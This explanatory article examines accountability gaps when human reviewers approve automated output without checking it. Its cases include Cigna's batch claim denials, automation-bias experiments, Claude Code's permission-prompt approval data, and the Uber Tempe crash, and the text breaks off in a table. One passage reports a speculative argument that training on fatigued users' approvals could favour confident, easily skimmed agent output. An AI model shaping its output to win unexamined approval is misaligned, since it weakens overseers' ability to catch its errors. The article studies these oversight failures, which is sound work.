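# Accountability gaps in human-in-the-loop AI: who answers when the human reviewer does not check

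## What is the accountability gap in human review of AI?

In human review of AI, a person (the reviewer) checks an automated system's output, or supervises the system while it runs, to catch errors before they do harm. Many organisations rely on human review, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A system has a "human in the loop" when a person must approve, or can stop, what it does. Sometimes the reviewer approves the output without examining it, and the review is then called nominal. An accountability gap exists when the people who control whether review works do not answer for its failure, or when the people who answer for its failure lacked that control.

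American health insurance offers a well-documented example. Many states require an insurer's own doctors to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Cigna kept a list, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and marked the mismatches for denial. Doctors employed as medical directors then signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

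Internal records showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. That would take twenty hours at the average speed, but 5,000 hours at five minutes a file, which is a month's work for about thirty doctors.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them, and that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In court, Cigna (2025) has since denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". PXDX is certainly cruder than a modern AI model, since Cigna's staff wrote its list and the software learned nothing from data. But a doctor who signs fifty denials in ten seconds is in much the same position whether the denials came from a lookup list or a language model.

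### Four kinds of responsibility

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was one of the patients. In 2021 a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, and Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried a medical director's signature. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Asking who was responsible for the first denial can mean at least four different things.

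Causal responsibility covers whoever or whatever contributed to the result. That includes the people who wrote the list, the executives who let doctors sign in bulk, and the doctor who signed. Moral responsibility is narrower because it covers only those who deserve blame, which usually depends on what they knew and could have done. Some philosophers hold that nobody meets those conditions for certain harms from automated systems, and they call this a responsibility gap.

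Accountability concerns what happens after someone acts. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave an influential definition of it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator or a manager. It may judge how the actor reached a decision, which psychologists call process accountability, or how the decision turned out, which they call outcome accountability.

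Cigna's doctors did answer to a forum, but for their speed. A monthly scorecard showed how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases. It did not measure how carefully they had reviewed a denial or whether the denial was right. An appeal could have raised both questions, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal, so it expected about 95% of denials to stand without a second review.

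Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. The patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who had signed the denials. Their health plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected Cigna's reading of that requirement, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding only whether the patients had a plausible claim, and he let part of the suit proceed. The parties were still taking depositions in August 2026, when they filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The trial date is 30 November 2027, so the question of who must pay, if anyone,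 may stay unsettled for more than four years after the suit began.

### Approving outputs and watching systems

Some reviewers approve a system's outputs before they take effect, as a Cigna medical director does by signing a denial. Others watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong, as a pilot does with an autopilot. Some writers use "human in the loop" only for people who approve and "on the loop" for people who watch, but in common use "human in the loop" covers both.

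Approvers are prone to commission errors, in which they follow a wrong recommendation despite available evidence against it. Monitors are more prone to omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An approver also signs each decision, so a bad one can be traced to a person, but a monitor who misses a problem may leave no record.

Neither job title is a good guide to how much the reviewer can change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a test from the theory of computation. It models the automated system as a program that pauses to ask a human questions, and counts a question as "real" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. An emergency stop does not count. If the program asks no real questions, the human can only halt it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. If it asks exactly one and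 outputs the human's answer, the human performs an endpoint action. If it can ask more than one, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance, the paper calls this involved interaction. The three cases correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction, respectively.

They illustrate this with a route planner. A driver given a single route can only take it or ignore it (trivial monitoring), while a driver given several labelled options picks among them (endpoint action). A planner that starts from "I want to visit my sibling" and then asks about dates, luggage and companions might recommend the train, and the driver will have shaped that answer throughout.

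By this test, a medical director who can turn a proposed denial into a payment performs an endpoint action, while one who can only sign a batch or leave it unsigned is a trivial monitor. But the test applies to a system's design, and a reviewer with full power to change the result can still approve it without reading.

### What a reviewer needs in order to check

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a deliberate activity: someone has to assign it to particular people, train them and fit them into the organisation. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature has no value in itself. The conditions they discuss can be summarised as five things a reviewer needs: time, information, skill, the authority to override (reject or change) the system's recommendations, and a reason to use that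 authority.

Time is the easiest to measure, and 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file. But more time would not have fixed the PXDX reviews because, according to former employees, the medical directors saw no patient records. Without the file, even a doctor with an hour for each claim could have confirmed only that the test did not match the diagnosis, which the software had already established.

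Skill can fade because the automation is good. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* how Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot returned control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots monitor more than they fly. When the plane stalled, the crew had enough height to recover by lowering the nose, but one pilot pulled it up. Elish cites loss of skill as one proposed explanation.

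A reviewer can have all of this and still lack a reason to check. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Dr Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years, kept finding the wrong name, body part or disease in files that nurses had prepared. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said that her bosses did not want to hear about the errors, and that in 2020 they warned her to work faster or risk losing her job. Nurses made these mistakes, not software, but a reviewer who caught an AI system's mistakes under the same managers would also learn that they valued speed over checking.

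A whole company can also have little reason to check. Since January 2026, WISeR, a federal pilot, has required Medicare patients in six states to seek advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial. But the companies earn a share of the savings when a request does not end in a payment, as Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, though they lose their fee for a case if the patient wins on appeal. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records, found that low quality scores reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%, and that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. This does not prove that clinicians are approving denials unread, but it does mean that their employers usually gain when they approve one.

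Reviewers control very little on this list. The provider, the organisation that makes the AI system, largely decides what information appears on the screen. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, sets the workload, trains the staff, grants the authority to override and writes the scorecards. Cigna was both provider and deployer. That leaves reviewers with control over their own attention, which is unreliable because of automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking other available information. The accountability gap arises when a provider or deployer withholds one of the five things on the list and the reviewer's name still goes on the decision.

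### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to that reviewer after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, and cooling water drained out through it. Backup pipes could not replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two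 days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed the valves' position. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. The core went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

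Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Yet the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Workers had tested the valves under instructions that cut corners to save time and money. Designers had not given the operators the readings they needed. All of these people had some control over the outcome, but the early coverage hardly mentioned them.

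Elish writes that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident, not in every automated system. No such zone formed around the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame fell on the manufacturer's software rather than on the technicians, who had had no way of seeing the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

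She examines public perception, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She notes that automation has made flying much safer and does not argue against it. Her evidence, a few famous accidents and their press coverage, shows that the pattern occurs but not how often.

### When nobody answers and when the wrong person does

Three Mile Island illustrates one form of the accountability gap, in which the wrong person is held accountable, or at least is held accountable for far more than they controlled. In the other form, nobody is held accountable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how this happens in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which Elish takes as a starting point. So many people contribute to a computer system that no single contribution stands out, which is known as the problem of many hands. People also accept bugs as a fact of life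 and blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for what it does.

For years the PXDX denials fit this second form. The people who wrote the list did not sign anything, and the doctors who signed the denials had not seen the patient's file. A former executive who helped conceive the programme said it had seemed to fall into a legal grey zone and that Cigna's lawyers had approved it. When reporters and then patients demanded an explanation, they demanded it mainly from the company, so the doctors never became a crumple zone in Elish's sense.

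Visibility probably accounts for much of the difference between the two cases. Each PXDX denial typically concerned a few hundred dollars, and most patients had no way of knowing that thousands of others had received one. A nuclear accident makes the front page, and the control room staff are the obvious people to ask about it.

The usual remedy when nobody answers is to put a named person in charge of approving each decision. If that person has the time, information, skill, authority and reason to check, the gap may close. If not, the remedy replaces one form of the gap with the other. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, and Chiodo and colleagues warn of laws that make reviewers scapegoats for failures outside their control. In WISeR, the named person is the clinician who must review each denial.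 Hanson reports that in May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The companies also employ or hire the clinicians, so they decide how long each has to read a file.

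## Why do people approve AI output without checking it?

Reviewers can approve AI output without checking it even when they have the information, time and authority to reject it, mainly because checking rarely turns up a mistake. If a system is right nineteen times in twenty, even a careful reviewer usually finds nothing wrong, and their attention drifts. Checking also takes more effort than approving, which usually takes one click. People come to trust a system that is usually right, or that simply writes well, and they extend that trust to its mistakes. People who stop doing a task themselves also get worse at it, so they may miss a mistake even when they do check.

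Psychologists studied these habits in aviation long before people began reviewing language model output. One of their experiments shows why the habits are hard to break.

### The monitoring aid

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simple flight simulator. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. The student had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, which happened 100 times over eight short flights. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

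The aid failed to announce six of the events. For six others, it gave an instruction that contradicted the gauges or the map. Skitka had told the students who used the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it, so the omission errors came from having the aid rather than from general carelessness. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct information was on their screens.

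The students underestimated the aid, so a belief that it was perfect does not explain their errors. They guessed that it announced 81% of events and gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when both figures were actually 94%. A reviewer can therefore believe that a system makes more mistakes than it does and still let its mistakes through. Their sense of responsibility is a better clue. Students who felt, according to the final questionnaire, that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and waypoints tended to have made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students may have been explaining their mistakes after the fact.

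The awkward part is the total score. Students with the aid handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for students without it. Skitka's averages show where the difference came from (the figures for the twelve events on which the aid failed follow by subtraction):

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
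| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

People using the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events than people without it, but about six fewer on the twelve events where the aid failed. An employer who looked at the totals would rightly keep the aid. But the employer would probably also say that a person was there to catch the aid's failures, and people using the aid were far worse at that than people working without it.

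A more reliable aid does not obviously solve this. It fails less often, which raises overall accuracy, but it also gives the person even less reason to check the gauges. The organisation can then truthfully report that accuracy has risen and that a human watches every flight, even as the human contributes less and less. If one of the remaining failures does serious harm, that human is still the person who was assigned to watch.

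The participants were students earning course credit in a game where nobody could get hurt. In a follow-up experiment, also with students, adding a second crew member did not reduce the errors.

### Effort and trust

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of effort directly in a much larger experiment, with 2,784 paid online workers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accurately cites it as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so takes extra work, but the original finding was less alarming than that summary suggests.

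Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI system had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect. Half the workers also had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as incorrect.

Workers who had to supply the right value objected less often, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The results aren't evidence that people gave up on the task. A small amount of extra work seems to have made them less willing to object, whether or not they had grounds to. This reluctance still matters wherever a wrong approval does more damage than a wrong rejection,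 as it would in a cancer clinic.

Workers also spent as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), and a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. Beck and colleagues suspect that most workers were already trying hard. If so, workers did check many of the wrong figures they approved, but missed the errors. An approved error looks the same whether the reviewer missed it or never checked, but more attention would fix only the skipped checks.

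Trust mattered too, mostly the trust workers already had in AI before the task. The researchers made the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how workers treated the other seven. But workers' attitudes to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier, predicted their performance. Those with a favourable view of AI let more errors through, and the sceptics were more accurate. Three figures may be too few to change anyone's mind, so the finding may not apply to a reviewer who has seen thousands of good outputs.

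People can also trust wrong answers after checking them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people answers from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and told them that the model was usually right but not always. After researching the answers online, participants were more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People tend to find support for an answer they expect to be right, so an employer cannot show that reviewers tested an answer just by showing that they opened the sources.

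Language models make this worse because they can produce polished prose with references whether or not the content is true. In a human colleague's work, clumsy writing or a missing reference is sometimes a useful warning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

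### Approving an agent's actions

The habit of approving shows up most clearly with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and 62% of users have at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

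Most of the commands are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

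An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why the classifier would replace the user as the default reviewer of most actions, so it had a reason to want the humans to do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, which matters for interpreting the decline over a session. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a real user could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

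The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. Part of the difference from permission requests is probably unrelated to vigilance, because users can reject a sound plan after changing their minds. But a plan also arrives when the user is thinking about the task, whereas a permission request interrupts other work and may be one of dozens that day.

Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue, as part of a broader argument that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails. The pilots of Air France 447 are an example. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents recreate the problem in office work. A user has to pursue a goal while following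 many actions in quick succession and judging whether each one is safe. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also write less code themselves, and over time may lose the skill needed to judge it.

They also make a more speculative argument. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, and they often judge agents partly by whether users approve of what the agents do. A tired user approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads well. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour confident, easily skimmed output, which the next tired user will approve even faster. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat every approval in the data as a careful one.

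Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, since a tired reviewer has to read and judge those too. Both arguments are reasonable, and the Claude Code figures suggest that many users who do adapt do so by turning the prompts off.

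There is much stronger evidence that repeated approvals tire reviewers than that using AI does lasting harm to their skills or thinking. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study that measured a loss of skill: after three months of working with AI, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. But they say research on AI and critical thinking is still at an early stage. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite about agents is developers' own accounts of losing focus. The feedback loop in training is a prediction, which they call "potential".

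### What a low override rate shows

Governments have used similar arrangements for years, and the few published figures show that officials almost always accept the computer's output. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories based on 24 pieces of information. The category determined what help a person could apply for, and people in the lowest one, about a third of the total, got very little. Clerks could override the software, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that they did so in just under 1% of cases.

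Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will suffer another attack. Officers kept its score in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had only limited data. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same 95% to a 2014 study, so the figure may not reflect what officers do now.

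In 2022, police near Madrid answered VioGén's 35 questions about Lobna Hemid, whose husband had attacked her. The software rated her risk as low, the officers accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later, her husband killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts the case but also reports that VioGén has reduced repeat attacks overall. If that is right, the police are much like Skitka's students, getting better results overall with the software but poorly equipped to catch its mistakes. Critics quoted in the press question the favourable results because they come from researchers who work on the tool with the government.

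It is tempting to read a 1% or 5% override rate as proof that review is nominal. The rate can't show that by itself, and a little arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a share *e* of the system's outputs are wrong, that the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong ones, and that the reviewer also rejects a share *f* of the right ones by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

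Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests, but that rate alone doesn't show what share of the dangerous requests they catch. Assuming for simplicity that they never reject a safe request, they catch every dangerous one if 3% of requests are dangerous. If 22% are dangerous, they catch only 13.6% of them, the same share as Anthropic's testers. A high rejection rate is just as ambiguous, since a reviewer who rejects outputs at random would produce one.

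To tell whether reviewers rarely override the AI because it is accurate or because they aren't checking, someone has to find out how many outputs were wrong, either by planting known errors, as Anthropic did, or by rechecking a sample of decisions. Review time can also settle the question. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per denial would be strong evidence that reviewers weren't checking, whatever the override rate.

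Even when reviewers let errors through, inattention may not be the reason. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Polish clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Jędrzej Niklas, who wrote that account, had earlier explained in an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. Some clerks may have read the whole file and disagreed with the computer's choice but left the category alone, and the statistics don't distinguish them from clerks who never opened the file.

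Clerks could also disagree in ways that the override figures would not capture. During the interview, they had to match what a jobseeker said to preset answers (22 for the main obstacle to finding work), which gave them some room to steer the score before the computer produced it. Niklas found that practice differed between offices. In many places the computer in effect decided, in others staff treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, and some decisions may have followed what the jobseeker wanted. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same Polish system, traces the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, and criticises earlier research in the field for concentrating on the limits of human thinking.

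### Experts on familiar ground

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people who were new to the task. Skitka tested students, and Beck and colleagues hired online workers to read emissions tables. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared 37 studies of people using AI to analyse data and make decisions. They found that automation bias appeared mostly among paid lay participants and was much weaker or absent among experts working on familiar tasks. One likely reason is that experts can often reach a decision from the raw data alone. A doctor who can read the patient's results can compare the recommendation with her own opinion, while a lay participant may have only the recommendation to go on.

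The studies differ in more than who took part, so expertise may not explain the whole gap, and the studies of experts do not all agree. But research on professionals at work also shows that they do not always approve output blindly. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of American caseworkers discussing whether to intervene in families. The caseworkers disregarded risk scores in the middle of the range, so they were not leaving every decision to the software. This does not show whether they were right to disregard those scores.

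*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most of the literature on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks. Error rates from these experiments are poor estimates of how often a radiologist or a judge will miss a mistake, so more studies of reviewers doing their actual jobs would help.

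Mitchell and colleagues warn that even experts rely too heavily on AI when a task falls slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Employers can easily create this situation because agents let staff take on work they could not have done alone.

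## When is it fair to blame a reviewer who did not check?

It is fair to blame a reviewer for letting a mistake through if the reviewer could have checked and knew, or should have known, that not checking was risky. Philosophers call these the control condition and the knowledge condition. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, treat the two together as enough for moral responsibility. They add that ignorance or inability excuses people only if they are not to blame for it. A surgeon who cannot control the scalpel because he is drunk is still to blame, since he could have stayed sober.

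A reviewer's ability to catch a mistake depends largely on having the time, information, skill and authority to override. A reviewer with all four may still lack a reason to check. A doctor whose managers punish slow work can still open the file, so the pressure reduces her blame without removing it. Debby Day kept checking at Cigna under that kind of pressure, but it would be harsh to demand the same of every reviewer.

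A reviewer can usually check the next item but may be unable to give every item full attention for a whole shift. Each of the students in Skitka's study could have looked at any one gauge, yet they missed many events. A single lapse therefore deserves less blame than giving up on checking altogether.

A reviewer meets the knowledge condition for blame by knowing that the system sometimes makes mistakes and that a mistake could hurt someone. The reviewer does not have to know that the particular output is wrong, and hardly anyone who approves a wrong output does. Managers who tell staff that the system is practically infallible give them a better excuse and take on more of the blame themselves.

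Lang and colleagues also describe a radiologist who does check. He looks at an X-ray and suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. A second radiologist who approved the same diagnosis without opening the image would have caused the same death, but would be much easier to blame, because the first radiologist weighed the evidence and made a defensible decision.

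### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that for some machines nobody meets the two conditions. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. This is fair because the operator can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do.

Blame is harder to assign when a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift's behaviour depended on what it had learned in the building, and the operator had no reliable description of what it would do. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concludes that society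 must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

In a footnote, Matthias dismisses human review as a solution. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist. Having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would be "the trivial solution", he writes, but if an expert were available, nobody would need the program. This argument is weak now that organisations routinely give AI systems to experts to save them time.

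His other objection has held up better. People cannot supervise a machine that has information they lack or works too fast for them to follow. He had flight controls and banks of lifts in mind, but the description also fits a Cigna medical director signing denials without the patients' records. Unlike in his examples, the technology did not make the information unavailable, and Cigna could have given its doctors the records.

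Cigna's list did not learn from data either, so Matthias's argument does not apply to it directly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning is only one source of the problem, since companies and bureaucracies produced it long before AI. They divide it into four gaps:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
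- **Moral accountability gap:** people cannot explain their own decisions to others, such as a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the AI she used reached its diagnosis.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
- **Active responsibility gap:** people who design, manage or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

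A reviewer who approves outputs without reading them creates a moral accountability gap even when every output is correct, because the reviewer cannot give the reasons for any of them. Whether there is also a culpability gap depends on whether the reviewer has a good excuse for not checking, and many excuses are weak.

### Negligence and recklessness

One reply to Matthias is that ordinary ideas of carelessness already cover most cases. People are negligent when they take less care than a reasonable person would, and reckless when they knowingly take a serious risk without justification. Neither requires them to predict the particular accident. A haulage company that skips brake inspections can be at fault without knowing which lorry will crash. The same is true of a hospital that lets doctors sign AI diagnoses without reading them, even if it does not know which patient will suffer.

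On this view, a machine's unpredictability is a reason to take more care with it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this for managers. They write that the head of a car company who puts a vehicle on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, "could and should have known better".

According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some harm will occur even after everyone has taken reasonable care. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable care with AI, and they worry about leaving the answer to engineers. The same uncertainty affects human review. Few people would defend the pace at Cigna, but it is much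 less obvious how long a doctor should spend on a routine claim.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the remaining gap matters. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the amount of responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people strongly intuit somebody should bear. So a gap might mean that the intuitions are wrong. According to Champagne, Königs grants that gaps exist but denies that they are a problem. Lang and colleagues want doctors, hospitals, programmers and their companies to share responsibility voluntarily for some errors that are not strictly their fault. Kiener (2025) argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm.

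Kiener's description seems the best fit for nominal review. When a reviewer approves a harmful output without reading it, several people could usually have prevented the harm, including the reviewer, the manager who set the workload and the executive who approved the arrangement, but in practice only one of them may be held responsible.

Negligence law may not help much when harm builds up from many small faults. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it is better suited to clear individual faults. They compare the problem to pollution, where it would probably make no sense to hold each person liable for a tiny share.

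### Culpable ignorance

Reviewers who did not check can usually say truthfully that they did not know the output was wrong, but only because they did not look. People are to blame for their ignorance when it results from an earlier choice for which they are to blame. The same two conditions apply to that choice: the person must have had control over it and some idea of what it might lead to.

Sometimes a reviewer clearly chooses not to check, as when a doctor decides to sign the whole batch before lunch or a programmer turns off an AI agent's permission prompts. In other cases, a reviewer may read the first hundred outputs closely and take in less and less of the next hundred without ever deciding to stop checking. It is hard to blame her unless she noticed, or should have noticed, that her attention was drifting and carried on anyway.

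The blame can also belong to someone other than the reviewer. Suppose a manager assigns 400 files a day to a reviewer who has time to read 100. The manager has in effect decided that 300 files will go unread, whoever does the job. Not knowing which of the 300 contain mistakes does not excuse the manager, because the workload prevents anyone from finding out. Cutting staff can have the same effect, and so can leaving one person alone for hours with a machine that rarely fails.

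Some writers hold whoever delegated a task responsible for it. Lang and colleagues attribute this view to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, and note that it might blame the radiologist they discuss, who chose to use the AI and defer to it. But for many reviewers, the employer chose to give the work to a machine and assigned them to check it, so the same principle would make the employer responsible.

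Santoni de Sio and Mecacci require the whole arrangement, including the people in it, to be designed for tracing. For each relevant action of the system, it should be possible to identify at least one person who understands what the system can and cannot do, knows they must answer for it, and is able to fulfil that role. Naming a reviewer on a form does not meet this requirement if the reviewer has no time to read.

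Blame for a missed check can be traced too far back through earlier decisions. The reviewer accepted the job, someone hired the manager, and shareholders wanted lower costs, but people who could not have foreseen that the checking would fail should not be blamed. It is hard to judge fairly in hindsight what someone could have foreseen, because a warning that looks obvious after a death may have been one of many beforehand.

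### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of these ideas because investigators documented both what the human monitor did and what her employer had decided beforehand. In 2018, Uber was testing its own self-driving system on public roads in Volvo XC90s. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of 18 March, her car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

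The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the driver's seat:

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
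| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
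| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

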